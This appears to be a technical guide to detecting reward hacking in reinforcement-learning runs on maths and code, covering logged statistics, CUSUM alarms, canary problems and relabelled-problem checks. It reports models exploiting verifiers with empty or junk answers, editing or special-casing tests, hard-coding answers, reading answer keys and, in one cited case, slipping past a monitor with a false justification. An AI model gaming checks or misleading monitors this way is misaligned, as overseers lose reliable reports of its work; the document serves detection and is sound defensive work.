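In one of the collapsed MATH runs, the policy wrote coherent solutions up to step 149, and then its responses shortened rapidly. At step 167, on a problem whose answer is 120, it wrote the programming term "AuthProvider" more than 30 times in a row, and the verifier accepted it. By step 170 the responses were empty. An engineer who looked at samples every 50 steps would have seen coherent solutions at step 149 and empty responses at step 199.

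These collapses differ more than one would expect from the 88% figure. A single grade-school run produced 5,629 of the false positives, or 43%. In the traced MATH run, the verifier accepted only 200 empty or nearly empty responses, although the policy wrote about 5,300 responses after step 170. If almost all of those were empty, the verifier accepted about 4% of them, so the reward probably fell, and someone watching only the reward curve would have noticed the collapse. Training itself also caused some of the shortening. When Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned the verifier to resist such tricks, no run collapsed by their definition, but responses in two of the ten MATH runs still shrank to under 30 words.

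An exploit can also show up in long responses. When the researchers replaced the yes-or-no verifier with the generative General-Verifier, all five seeds collapsed, with about half of each run's 8,000 responses counted as false positives. General-Verifier approved responses that were cut off at the length limit or contained no answer, because it wrote an answer into its own reasoning and then judged that answer. The cut-off responses were as long as the limit allowed, so an alarm set only for short responses would miss them.

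### What to log at every step

Each statistic below should be computed separately for accepted and rejected responses. Suppose the verifier accepts half of all responses throughout the run, and 3% of responses are empty, all of them rejected. If the policy later writes just as many empty responses, but only on problems where the verifier accepts them, their share stays at 3% overall but rises from zero to 6% among accepted responses.

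Response length is better logged as quantiles than as a mean. In a step of 256 responses with a mean length of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 200, the sampling error of the mean is 12.5 tokens. If 6% of the responses become a single brace, the mean drops by 24 tokens, about twice the sampling error, but the 5th percentile (the length that 5% of responses fall below) drops to about one token. An exploit in 2% of responses leaves the 5th percentile almost unchanged, so the log should also include the 1st percentile. The 95th and 99th percentiles can similarly detect exploits that produce pages of gibberish.

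The share of empty responses should include those that contain only spaces. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of MATH problems. A monitor should show the share of empty responses next to the share of truncated ones, which hit the length limit before the policy finished. Rejected truncated responses are ordinary, but if the verifier accepts many that contain no final answer, someone should read them.

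A normal response has one boxed answer. If a response has no box, other text can reach the checker, which is how a lone brace gets there in the setup of Lyu and colleagues. A response with several boxes may be listing guesses, which earns reward if the checker accepts any match.

A short script can also sort each extracted answer into a type, such as integer, fraction, expression, interval or plain text, and compare it with the type of the reference answer. This makes it easy to spot an accepted "{" where the reference is an integer. The type can also shift in subtler exploits. Gupta and Joshi cite a logic task in which the policy was meant to state a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels that followed from it. Trained models listed the labels instead, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

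Logging the ten most common five-word openings, with their shares, is enough to track how responses begin. "Thought Process:" would have risen on this list long before its share reached 94%. Li, Wu and Liu also found more than 200 responses like "You are a helpful assistant" in the grade-school runs, as if the policy were copying its own instructions.

Honest answers repeat too, so the frequency of each answer string needs to be compared with its frequency in the answer key. If 10% of the problems in a batch have the answer 2, then "2" should make up about 10% of the correct answers. A sharper test is to look for a string that the verifier accepts against two unequal references. If it accepts a brace for 42 on one problem and for 0.3 on another, it must be wrong at least once, so this test needs no grader. The exceptions are that the letter "B" can be right for two different references if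 both problems are multiple choice, and "180 minutes" can match both "3 hours" and "180".

Token entropy measures how undecided the policy is about its next token. If the policy gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is 0.69 with two equally likely tokens, 0.33 with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and zero when the policy is certain. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) defines the entropy of a policy as the average of these values over sampled responses. If half of the 256 responses become lone braces, they contribute about 250 tokens while the other half contribute about 51,000, so an average over all tokens would hardly move. The log should therefore average within each response first, then across responses.

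The last statistic is how likely each response is under the starting checkpoint, the frozen copy of the policy from before training. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, use the average log-probability per token:

ℓ = (1/T) Σ log π₀(token *t*, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens and π₀ is the starting checkpoint. This requires at most one extra pass of the response through the model. Many runs already keep the starting checkpoint in memory to penalise the policy for drifting from it.

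The average log-probability should include the token that ends the response. "Thought process:" is an ordinary way to begin a solution, but stopping there is odd. Suppose the starting policy gives its three tokens log-probabilities of −2.0, −0.1 and −0.1, and gives the end token −12. The average is −0.7 without the end token and −3.6 with it. An empty response contains only the end token, so without it the average is undefined, and logging code may silently drop these responses, which are important to catch.

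### Reading entropy and likelihood together

These two statistics are more useful as a pair, because a simple identity connects them. Call the negative log-probability of a token its surprise. Averaged over the tokens that the policy samples,

surprise under the starting policy = surprise under the current policy + divergence from the starting policy

The surprise under the current policy is an estimate of its entropy. When a policy only becomes more confident in what it already preferred, surprise falls under both the current and the starting policy. When it moves to text that the starting policy rarely wrote, surprise falls under the current policy but rises under the starting one. The surge in divergence that Zhao and colleagues saw fits this second pattern. A policy that learns a new way to solve problems can produce the same pattern, so it is a reason to read the responses but doesn't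 prove an exploit.

Yoon and colleagues tested the likelihood of responses under the starting policy on instruction following, where a program checks constraints such as "use exactly five numbers" but not whether the response answers the request. Across five policy configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while answer quality, as rated by a large model, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The likelihood also fell, but it stayed close to its starting level under a corrected reward that preserved quality. They computed the likelihood from the request alone, leaving out the constraints. Mathematics problems have no such split, so the effect may differ in size there.

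Likelihood can also rise during an exploit, because a phrase repeated many times becomes very predictable and the starting policy gives it a high probability. The alarm should therefore cover rises as well as falls. Some exploits are also natural text. To fool yes-or-no verifiers, Li, Wu and Liu built strings from words that language models considered likely. For each problem, the most natural of these strings had a perplexity between 1 and 100 under a 7-billion-parameter model, or an average log-probability between 0 and −4.6. Strings from a method that ignores naturalness had perplexities between a million and a hundred million, or average log-probabilities of −14 to −18. A filter tuned to catch random-looking strings would let most of the natural ones through.

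### Detecting the change

Eight statistics, each split in two, are too many to watch by eye for thousands of steps. A limit of three standard deviations, as in the alarm for disagreement rates, catches large jumps but is slow to catch a small, lasting shift. The statistician E. S. Page published the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test in 1954 to detect such shifts. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) runs it along the token entropies of a prompt to find where an attacker's text begins. The same calculation works on the statistics from a training run.

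Let *x* be the reading, and let μ and σ be its normal mean and standard deviation. First standardise it, z = (x − μ)/σ. Then update a running sum that can't go below zero:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The slack *k* is the excess that the test ignores at each reading, commonly set to half the shift worth detecting. Random fluctuations cancel out in S while a lasting shift accumulates, and the test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold *h*.

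Every ten steps, a hypothetical run logs the percentage of accepted responses shorter than 20 tokens. The normal mean is 2.0, the standard deviation is 0.5, k is 0.5 and h is 4.

| Reading | Short accepted responses (%) | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
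| 8 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 4.8 |

The test raises an alarm at reading 10. A simple threshold would not have done so by then, because no single reading reached the three-sigma limit of 3.5%. The sum was last at zero at reading 6, so the shift probably began around reading 7.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The next table gives average waiting times for independent, normally distributed readings with a known mean and standard deviation. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation with k = 0.5.

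| Rule | Readings between false alarms | Readings to catch a shift of 1σ | Readings to catch a shift of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above 3σ | 741 | 44 | 6 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 338 | 8 | 3 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 938 | 10 | 4 |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | 19,100 | 16 | 6 |

Watching eight statistics for both accepted and rejected responses, each for rises and falls, takes 32 detectors. If each raises a false alarm every 938 readings on average and they are independent, one of them will do so about every 29 readings. With h = 8, false alarms would come about every 600 readings, or 6,000 training steps at ten steps per reading. Detecting a 1σ shift would then take 160 steps, which would be far too late for some of the exploits in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues. It makes sense to reserve the low thresholds for the few statistics that should stay at zero in a healthy run, such as the number of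 empty accepted responses. Their standard deviation is close to zero, which makes z meaningless, so a plain count works better. If the verifier has never accepted an empty response before, three such acceptances within ten steps are reason enough to investigate.

### How length and entropy move in healthy runs

CUSUM treats every lasting change as a shift, including those from normal training. Length and entropy both drift during normal training, and a drift of 0.1σ per reading pushes the sum past h = 5 after about 15 readings.

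Response length often falls at the start of training. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) tested several rewards on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems, and responses got shorter over the first 30 steps with every reward, probably because the policy was learning the required format. With a reward for format and length, responses then grew again, by 14% in the final stage, while average accuracy improved by 10.5%. In *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), responses grew, shrank, recovered and then levelled off in a run with no reported exploit.

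Better accuracy can shorten responses. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained on sets of four AIME problems that the starting policy solved 16% to 38% of the time. Responses became shorter as accuracy rose on every set and with two training algorithms. An exploit that submits a lone brace also raises acceptance and shortens responses. The low quantiles of length help to tell the two apart, because a policy that has learned to write shorter solutions still produces much more text than a single brace.

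The training formula is part of the explanation. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so a token in a 100-token response counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token response. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this weighting pushes a policy towards short responses when most of its answers are right, and away from them when most are wrong. The effect is small in GRPO, where the two pushes roughly balance, and larger in the GSPO variant, which limits updates per response instead of per token.

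The choice of training problems can also affect response length. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several ways of picking problems from MATH. One method skips problems that the policy already solves every time, so the remaining ones get harder. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter policy's responses grew sharply longer late in the run. On problems it cannot solve, a policy tends to keep writing until it reaches the length limit.

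Response length can also shift widely in normal training on other tasks. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) trained several models to forecast the effects of transit incidents. Responses from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 shrank from about 1,700 tokens to between 600 and 800 with one prompt, and grew from about 900 to between 1,400 and 1,600 with another. In *CodeReasoner* (2025), the average length fell while the reward tripled, because the policy learned to finish within the length limit and truncated responses dropped to 5%. In the most extreme case, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shrank responses almost to zero because the policy learned to answer without reasoning, which raises the reward even when the verifier makes no error.

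Entropy is an even worse guide to the health of a run, because it falls in nearly all of them. *PAEC* (2026) compared four training methods, and entropy dropped rapidly at the start with each. With plain GRPO it kept falling to a very low level. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes entropy decay to near zero as common in long runs. Entropy would fall if the model learned that the verifier accepts a lone brace, but it would also fall over another thousand steps of training without any exploit.

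Settings unrelated to the verifier also change entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three: the cap on how far one update can move a probability, the number of updates that reuse the same responses, and the diversity of the training problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that the cap changes entropy even when rewards are random, which contradicts a formula that predicts constant entropy in that case. The same paper notes that earlier studies disagree about whether low entropy harms accuracy. Entropy is still worth logging because very low entropy can mean that GRPO's groups have become too uniform for the policy to learn much from them.

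Several practices reduce false alarms. The responses to one problem come from the same policy at the same step, so comparing accepted responses with rejected ones removes drift that affects both. This comparison stops working once every response in the group uses the exploit, because none are rejected. Logging the metrics by problem difficulty separates a change in the policy from a change in the mix of problems. A moving baseline, such as the average of the previous 100 steps, adjusts to slow drift, but it also adjusts to an exploit that spreads slowly, so a fixed baseline is worth keeping as well.

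Exploits are hardest to detect at the start of a run, because length and entropy change most in the first few dozen steps and an exploit can take hold at step 40. Normal learning should not make empty accepted responses, mismatched answer types, or the same string accepted for unequal reference answers more common during those steps, so alarms for them can be active from the first update.

### Exploits that leave the surface unchanged

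In one run with the hardened verifier, the policy had to compute sin 600°. It correctly reduced the angle to 240° but placed it in the fourth quadrant instead of the third and boxed a wrong answer, which the verifier accepted. The response had a normal length, one box, an answer of the right type and reasoning to which any model would assign high probability, so nothing in the log would have drawn attention to it.

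Near-miss numbers such as 12001 for 12000 pass in the same way. A harmless first word such as "Certainly" appears in the list of openings but looks like a change of style. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a shortcut of this kind can be invisible in any single response and become clear only when someone compares early checkpoints with late ones. That is a good reason to store a few hundred responses from the starting policy and their statistics.

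Collapse may also be less typical of stronger policies. When Li, Wu and Liu replaced their half-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter one, the verifier accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong responses in three runs. None reached their threshold of 200, but on average about 15% of the accepted responses were wrong. The true number of wrong responses may be higher, because their check counts a response as correct if it contains the reference answer anywhere. Two of the three grade-school runs that did collapse still averaged 34 and 40 words, above the researchers' 30-word cutoff for a collapse in length.

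The table lists what each statistic can show among accepted responses.

| Statistic | Exploits it can show | Exploits it misses | Healthy change that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length quantiles | Lone symbols, bare openings, pages of gibberish | A wrong answer after ordinary working | Learning the format, leaner solutions, harder problems |
| Empty or truncated share | Empty responses, unfinished work that the verifier completes | Any response that ends normally | More truncation on harder problems |
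| Number of boxes | Skipping the box, listing guesses | One wrong answer in one box | Learning to use the box |
| Answer type against the reference | Symbols or text in place of a number | 12001 for 12000 | An equivalent form with units |
| Common openings | A fixed opening phrase | Tricks in the middle or at the end | Settling into one style |
| One string accepted for unequal references | Any fixed string that works on many problems | Answers that change with the problem | Multiple-choice letters |
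| Token entropy | A takeover by one string | Anything in a minority of responses | Almost any training |
| Likelihood under the starting checkpoint | Text the starting policy rarely wrote | Patterns it already wrote, near-miss numbers | New solution methods |

None of the checks in the table catches a wrong answer of the right type that follows a page of plausible work. Detecting one requires checking the answer or testing the reasoning text.

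### Statistics that training also controls

Teams sometimes deliberately hold one of these statistics steady, which stops it from working as an alarm. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* kept length stable by rewarding individual reasoning steps and penalising length. Without the penalty, responses grew without limit. *PAEC* penalises the policy whenever its entropy falls below a floor, so an exploit that would have lowered entropy further may not show up in that statistic. When Yoon and colleagues directly rewarded likelihood under the starting checkpoint, the policy learned to repeat phrases, which raised the likelihood without improving the answers. Their final method gives no reward to a response whose likelihood exceeds that of the starting policy's own answer to the plain request.

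A weak penalty on divergence from the starting policy leaves some of the signal intact. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, the penalty had a coefficient of 0.01, and the divergence surged anyway. Monitoring a run with a strong penalty would require statistics that the penalty doesn't affect, such as answer types and repeated strings.

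## Planting canary problems that no honest response can pass

Counts of length, format and repeated strings only reveal exploits that make responses look odd. A canary problem can also reveal exploits in normal-looking responses, because an honest response to it can earn a reward only by luck. Any response to a canary that the training verifier accepts is therefore worth reading.

Canary problems are named after canary tokens in computer security, which are credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use points to an intruder. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes canaries in a system that repeatedly rewrites prompts to raise a test score. Some agents had earned perfect scores by reading cached answer keys, and in one case the pass rate was 100% when true capability was 68%. Wahi's remedy was to plant a case in each test suite that honest analysis can't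 pass, so that a perfect score triggers an audit. This is one engineer's field report about rewriting prompts, not training a model.

### Three ways to build a canary

The simplest canary is a normal problem with a deliberately wrong reference answer. Suppose a problem asks for 17 × 24, which is 408, and the team stores 652 as the reference. An honest policy writes 408 and the verifier rejects it. A policy that has learned to exploit the verifier by writing a lone brace does so here too, and the verifier accepts it about as often as on other problems.

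An honest policy passes only if it mistakenly answers 652. If its wrong answers were random integers from 0 to 999, at most 0.1% of its responses would pass. But real mistakes cluster around particular numbers. If the policy forgets a carry and answers 388 in 5% of its responses, those responses would pass if the stored answer were 388. The team should therefore sample the starting policy several times and store a number it never gave.

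The policy never sees the reference, so it responds to this canary exactly as it would to the original problem. The team can therefore reuse saved training responses and have the training verifier grade them again against a wrong reference, such as the answer to another problem of the same type. Ten steps of 256 responses give 2,560 such tests, and the only extra computation is the verifier calls.

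Wrong reference answers are useless as canaries if the verifier never receives a reference, as in Wang's experiments. They can also cause false alarms if a generative verifier solves the problem itself and accepts the correct answer, 408, instead of the stored 652, because honest responses would then pass.

A contradictory problem has no correct answer. An example is "A rectangle has perimeter 20 and area 30. What is the square of its diagonal?" No such rectangle exists, because a perimeter of 20 allows an area of at most 25. A careful policy points this out, while a careless one squares the sum of the length and width, subtracts twice the area and gets 100 − 60 = 40. An exploiting policy writes whatever the verifier accepts. If the stored reference is 40, careless but honest responses may pass most of the time, so the reference should be an unrelated number such as 57. Honest responses then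 pass by chance as rarely as they do on a solvable problem with a wrong reference.

Some canaries leave out a fact that the solution needs. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) gives an example based on a competition problem. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that fact, many answers are possible. An honest policy should say so, but a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

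Neither 7 nor 37 would be a safe reference here. A policy that remembers the competition problem may answer 7 without the missing fact, just as Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered many truncated MATH-500 problems correctly. Using an unrelated number as the reference brings the chance rate back close to zero.

Contradictory and incomplete problems also work with verifiers that have no reference answer. The count of accepted responses must then exclude those that correctly say the problem has no answer, since the verifier may be right to accept them.

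### Honest policies stop refusing

The rate at which the policy refuses to answer impossible problems also falls in runs with a sound checker, so a fall doesn't reliably indicate a new exploit. Shi and colleagues used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the DeepScaleR problems with a rule-based reward. Every test question included the instruction to box "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. The other three models ended at 0% or 1%.

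*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a likely but conjectural explanation for why policies guess instead of refusing. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a refusal earns nothing and a guess sometimes earns something, so training favours guessing even with a perfect verifier. The alarm should therefore depend on how many canary responses the verifier accepts, not on how many answers the policy invents.

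### How many responses, and how many acceptances

If a fraction *p* of canary responses pass, the chance that at least one of *n* responses passes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the policy uses an exploit on 1% of canary responses and the verifier accepts it every time. A check of 256 responses then has a 1 − 0.99^256, or 92%, chance of catching the exploit at least once. With the fine-tuned verifier that accepts a lone brace on only 63% of problems, the chance *p* that a response uses the exploit and passes falls to 0.63%, and the chance of catching it falls to 80%.

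Detecting rarer exploits takes more responses. An exploit that passes on 0.1% of responses shows up in only 23% of checks with 256 responses. Regrading 2,560 saved responses against wrong references raises the probability to 92%. Canaries still can't detect an exploit that the policy has barely begun to use. In one control run by Lyu and colleagues, a policy without planted patterns wrote only five responses from the known exploit families among 76,800. At that rate, about one in 60 checks of 256 canary responses would contain such a response.

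A single acceptance would be a good alarm if honest responses never passed. The next table assumes that 0.1% of them do.

| Different canaries accepted, out of 256 | False alarm in 100 checks | Catches an exploit that passes on 1% | Catches one that passes on 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | almost certain | 92% | over 99% |
| 2 or more | 94% | 73% | over 99% |
| 3 or more | 21% | 47% | 98% |
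| 4 or more | 1.5% | 25% | 95% |

A threshold of four acceptances gives few false alarms, but three times out of four it misses an exploit that passes on 1% of responses. Reducing the rate at which honest responses pass by chance helps more than adjusting the threshold. If that rate is only 0.01%, a threshold of two acceptances gives a false alarm in about 3% of runs with 100 checks and still catches 73% of exploits that pass on 1% of responses.

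To measure the chance rate, the team can sample the starting policy 16 times on each of 256 canaries. If none of the 4,096 responses pass, the rate is below about 0.07% with 95% confidence. These samples must be separate from the ones used to choose the wrong references, because the references were picked to match none of those earlier samples.

The count should include each canary only once per check, so that one badly built problem doesn't set off the alarm by itself. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns that a pass can also result from coincidence, ambiguous wording or an unrelated bug in the evaluator, so it is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. Wahi also recommends leaving canaries out of the ordinary accuracy score, because problems with invalid answers would distort it.

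Generating new canary responses takes little extra compute. In a run with 256 training responses per step, generating 256 more every ten steps adds 10%. In a run with 8,192 responses per step, like that of Huang and colleagues, generating the same number adds 0.3%.

### ImpossibleBench

The best-known experiment with impossible problems, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the task description. In the one-off version, a test that expected f(2) to equal 4 expects 5 instead. In the conflicting version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The researchers told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so any pass meant the model had broken the instructions.

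ImpossibleBench has 103 tasks of each version from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and 349 of each from SWE-bench, a set of bug fixes in real software projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug-fix tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest tasks. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test input, or counted calls and returned a different result the second time. In one case GPT-5 created an object that compares as equal to any string.

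Small changes to the instructions had large effects. On the conflicting contest tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. On the conflicting bug-fix tasks, allowing the models to flag a task for human attention cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. A mathematics canary should therefore use the same prompt as the training problems. If only the canary prompt invited the policy to report flawed problems, the canaries would understate how often the policy cheats in training.

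These percentages don't predict what a mathematics policy will do. The models in the experiment had finished training, and they could read and edit the tests. When the researchers hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. A mathematics policy can't see the reference answer either, so to cheat it has to find an answer that the verifier accepts without that information.

Impossible tasks also provide confirmed examples of cheating, which are useful for testing other monitors. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read transcripts and flag cheating. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the successful cheats on contest tasks but only 42% to 65% on bug-fix tasks. In one case, a cheating model escaped detection by claiming that the wrong behaviour preserved backward compatibility.

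### Checking the canaries themselves

A canary fails if an honest response can pass it. Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact or making a condition ambiguous. Two of them reviewed a random sample of 300 questions and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits valid, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. The reviewers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52), which suggests that it is hard to tell whether a competition problem is unanswerable.

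If 13% of 256 such canaries remain answerable, a policy that solves 40% of those 33 problems would produce 13 honest acceptances per check, provided the team kept the original references. Storing an unrelated reference for every canary avoids this, because any problem that is still answerable then has a wrong reference.

Zhong and colleagues checked their altered tests by running the original correct solution and an empty solution against them. On the SWE-bench tasks, they removed the 8.8% of one-off alterations and 3.4% of conflicting ones that let either solution pass. A canary can also fail by rejecting everything, exploits included. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later used the benchmark and dropped another 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files had faults such as no longer compiling. A model can look honest on such tasks because the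 test doesn't run.

The equivalent checks for a mathematics canary are to submit the true answer, an empty response, and a string that the verifier is known to accept on other problems. The true answer and the empty response should fail. The known exploit should pass on roughly the expected share of canaries, and if it never does, the canary set-up is broken. A team can also test the whole alarm on a short run with a deliberately bad verifier. Lyu and colleagues tested their monitor this way, using a verifier that accepted every unboxed answer. The policy exploited the verifier from step 150, after about 300 accepted responses.

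### Matching and refreshing

Canaries should mostly resemble hard training problems, because GRPO rewards exploits most strongly on those. An exploit that the policy uses only when it can't solve a problem will rarely appear on canaries made from easy ones. Gupta and Joshi cite supporting evidence from a study in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator. The policy tried to cheat early on, failed and gave up, but later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce. This is also a reason to keep checking after several readings show no exploits.

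In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier bug-fix tasks. The researchers suggest that even a shortcut may require understanding a large codebase, which takes longer on difficult tasks. Answering with a lone brace requires no understanding of the problem, so this explanation probably doesn't apply to crude mathematics exploits. It might apply to subtler ones, such as a convincing but invalid argument, and including some easy canaries as a precaution takes little effort.

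The policy can't learn canaries that it never trains on, but a fixed set still becomes outdated. Problems that were hard at step 100 may be easy at step 2,000, and the set may lack a type of problem that the team later adds to training. Canaries reused in a later project may also end up in a training set. Replacing half of the set at intervals keeps it current, and keeping the other half fixed allows a direct comparison with the starting policy.

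### What happens if the policy trains on them

Canary responses must never contribute to a training update. An honest policy never solves a problem whose reference is wrong, so if the verifier accepts a brace as the answer, GRPO reinforces that response as strongly as a rare correct solution to a very hard problem. No correct response can earn reward to compete with it, so training on the canary can teach the policy only exploits and the wrong reference answer.

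Some training sets accidentally contain problems that no honest response can pass. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports nine among 154 coding problems. In one, any pair of the form (A, 1) was a valid answer to the first example, but the tests accepted only (20250126, 1). OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers on four of the nine faulty problems, compared with one of the 145 sound ones. Anthropic's Claude Code did so on three of the nine and on 2.1% of the sound ones. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large. In a mathematics set, problems with wrong stored answers similarly let exploits earn reward where honest responses can't, so it is worth removing them before the run and keeping them as possible canaries.

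A team might try to avoid the problem by rewarding refusal on the canaries. Shi and colleagues tested this kind of training by replacing some of the training problems with unanswerable ones and giving a reward of 1 for boxing "I don't know". With 10% unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B ended up refusing 73% of the problems in their own unanswerable test set, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Its refusal rate on factual questions also rose, from 1% to 94%. With only 1% unanswerable problems, refusal rates stayed low.

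The training also reduced accuracy on answerable problems. With the 10% mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 85% on grade-school problems, compared with 90% after ordinary training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 47% on 40 competition problems, compared with 55%. With a 50% mixture, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Rewarding a model for refusing unanswerable problems may be worthwhile if it teaches the model to admit ignorance, but it makes those problems unreliable as canaries. The policy may learn to refuse problems that look impossible while still using an exploit on ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues didn't test this, since their verifier was a simple rule with no planted weakness. A team that trains on unanswerable problems should use normal problems with wrong reference answers as its canaries, because the policy can't tell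 them apart from its training problems.

### What canaries miss

A canary whose reference is far from the true answer doesn't catch near-miss exploits. If the true answer is 12000 and the stored reference is 57, a policy that writes 12001 fails. The team could store 12001 instead, but a tolerant verifier would then accept honest responses of 12000 from the first step. Those passes would show a flaw in the verifier but not whether the policy has learned to exploit it.

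Canaries also miss memorised answers. A policy that saw the training problems and their answers during pretraining can write the right answer without solving anything, and that answer fails on a canary. Wahi's canaries caught a different kind of leak, in which an agent reads the answer key and copies the planted wrong answer. A mathematics policy could do this only with access to files or tools.

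Canaries can miss an exploit that depends on a type of problem they don't include. If a verifier mishandles intervals and every canary asks for an integer, the number of canaries passed stays at zero however far the exploit spreads. The canaries should therefore cover the same answer types as the training set, with enough of each type to count separately. If 10% of 256 canaries ask for intervals, an exploit that passes on 5% of those shows up in only about 73% of checks.

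Honest responses can pass a canary if its wrong reference answer is easy to guess. Suppose a policy answers a four-option multiple-choice problem correctly 60% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the wrong options. Then 13% of its responses will match a wrong reference, and ten such canaries would produce an average of 1.3 acceptances per check. Yes-or-no questions are worse, and small integers such as 0, 1 and 2 are also poor references because they are common wrong answers.

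Finally, a policy could in principle recognise a canary and behave honestly on it. Wahi mentions this possibility but has not observed it. If canaries earn no reward, training does not directly encourage this behaviour. Regrading saved responses rules it out, because the policy wrote them for ordinary training problems.

A related approach plants a loophole instead of an impossible problem. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds known loopholes to text-based games, so that a program can check with certainty whether a model used one. This measures how readily a model uses loopholes that someone designed, while a canary problem can also reveal loopholes that nobody has thought of.

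### Checking one answer on a relabelled problem

A canary is a problem that every honest response fails. One can also build a pair of problems that an honest response must pass together. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) built such pairs in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* for the logic task mentioned earlier, in which models listed labels instead of stating a rule.

Each problem lists several trains, their cars, and which trains go east. The model must find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier, an ordinary program, applies the answer to the given trains and checks whether the directions match. An answer that lists "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" also passes.

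The test works as follows.

1. Take the model's answer to the original problem.
2. Make a copy of the problem in which every train and car has a new name, so that train0 might become t1. Colours and other properties stay the same.
3. Run the same answer on both versions.
4. Flag the answer if it passes the original and fails the copy.

The rule about red cars still works when the names change, but a list of names fails because train0 no longer exists. The test needs neither a second response nor a language model as a grader. It also catches lists disguised as rules, such as one GPT-5 wrote that only named individual cars one after another. A check for proper rule syntax would have accepted it.

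Helff and colleagues first tested finished models on 1,000 problems each. GPT-5-nano gave 184 such answers on the 250 hardest problems. Across all models, they counted 40 in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half, although GPT-5-nano accounted for nearly three quarters of the total. Models they believe had no training of this kind gave none, but they had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. The open model Olmo-3-32B also gave none, while Olmo-3.1-32B, which had longer reinforcement learning, gave 13. These numbers are small, but they fit the concern that longer runs may find exploits that shorter ones miss.

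They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each, changing only the reward. One run used the original verifier, and the other required the answer to work on the renamed copy. In both runs, they recorded the two scores, each out of 10.

In the run with the original verifier, the training reward and the score on the renamed problems stayed close until about step 250. Then the reward kept climbing while the score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero throughout. A monitor that stopped after 200 steps would have flagged neither run. Each reward was tested in only one run, though, so step 250 is weak evidence of when the gap would appear with another seed or model.

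Helff and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to mathematics. The method doesn't transfer directly, because a mathematics answer is usually a single number, and renaming the people in a word problem doesn't change it. A team could change the numbers in the problem instead, but the policy would then have to write a new response. The team could generate 500 pairs of original and altered problems, compute the new answers with a program, and compare the acceptance rates on the two sets.

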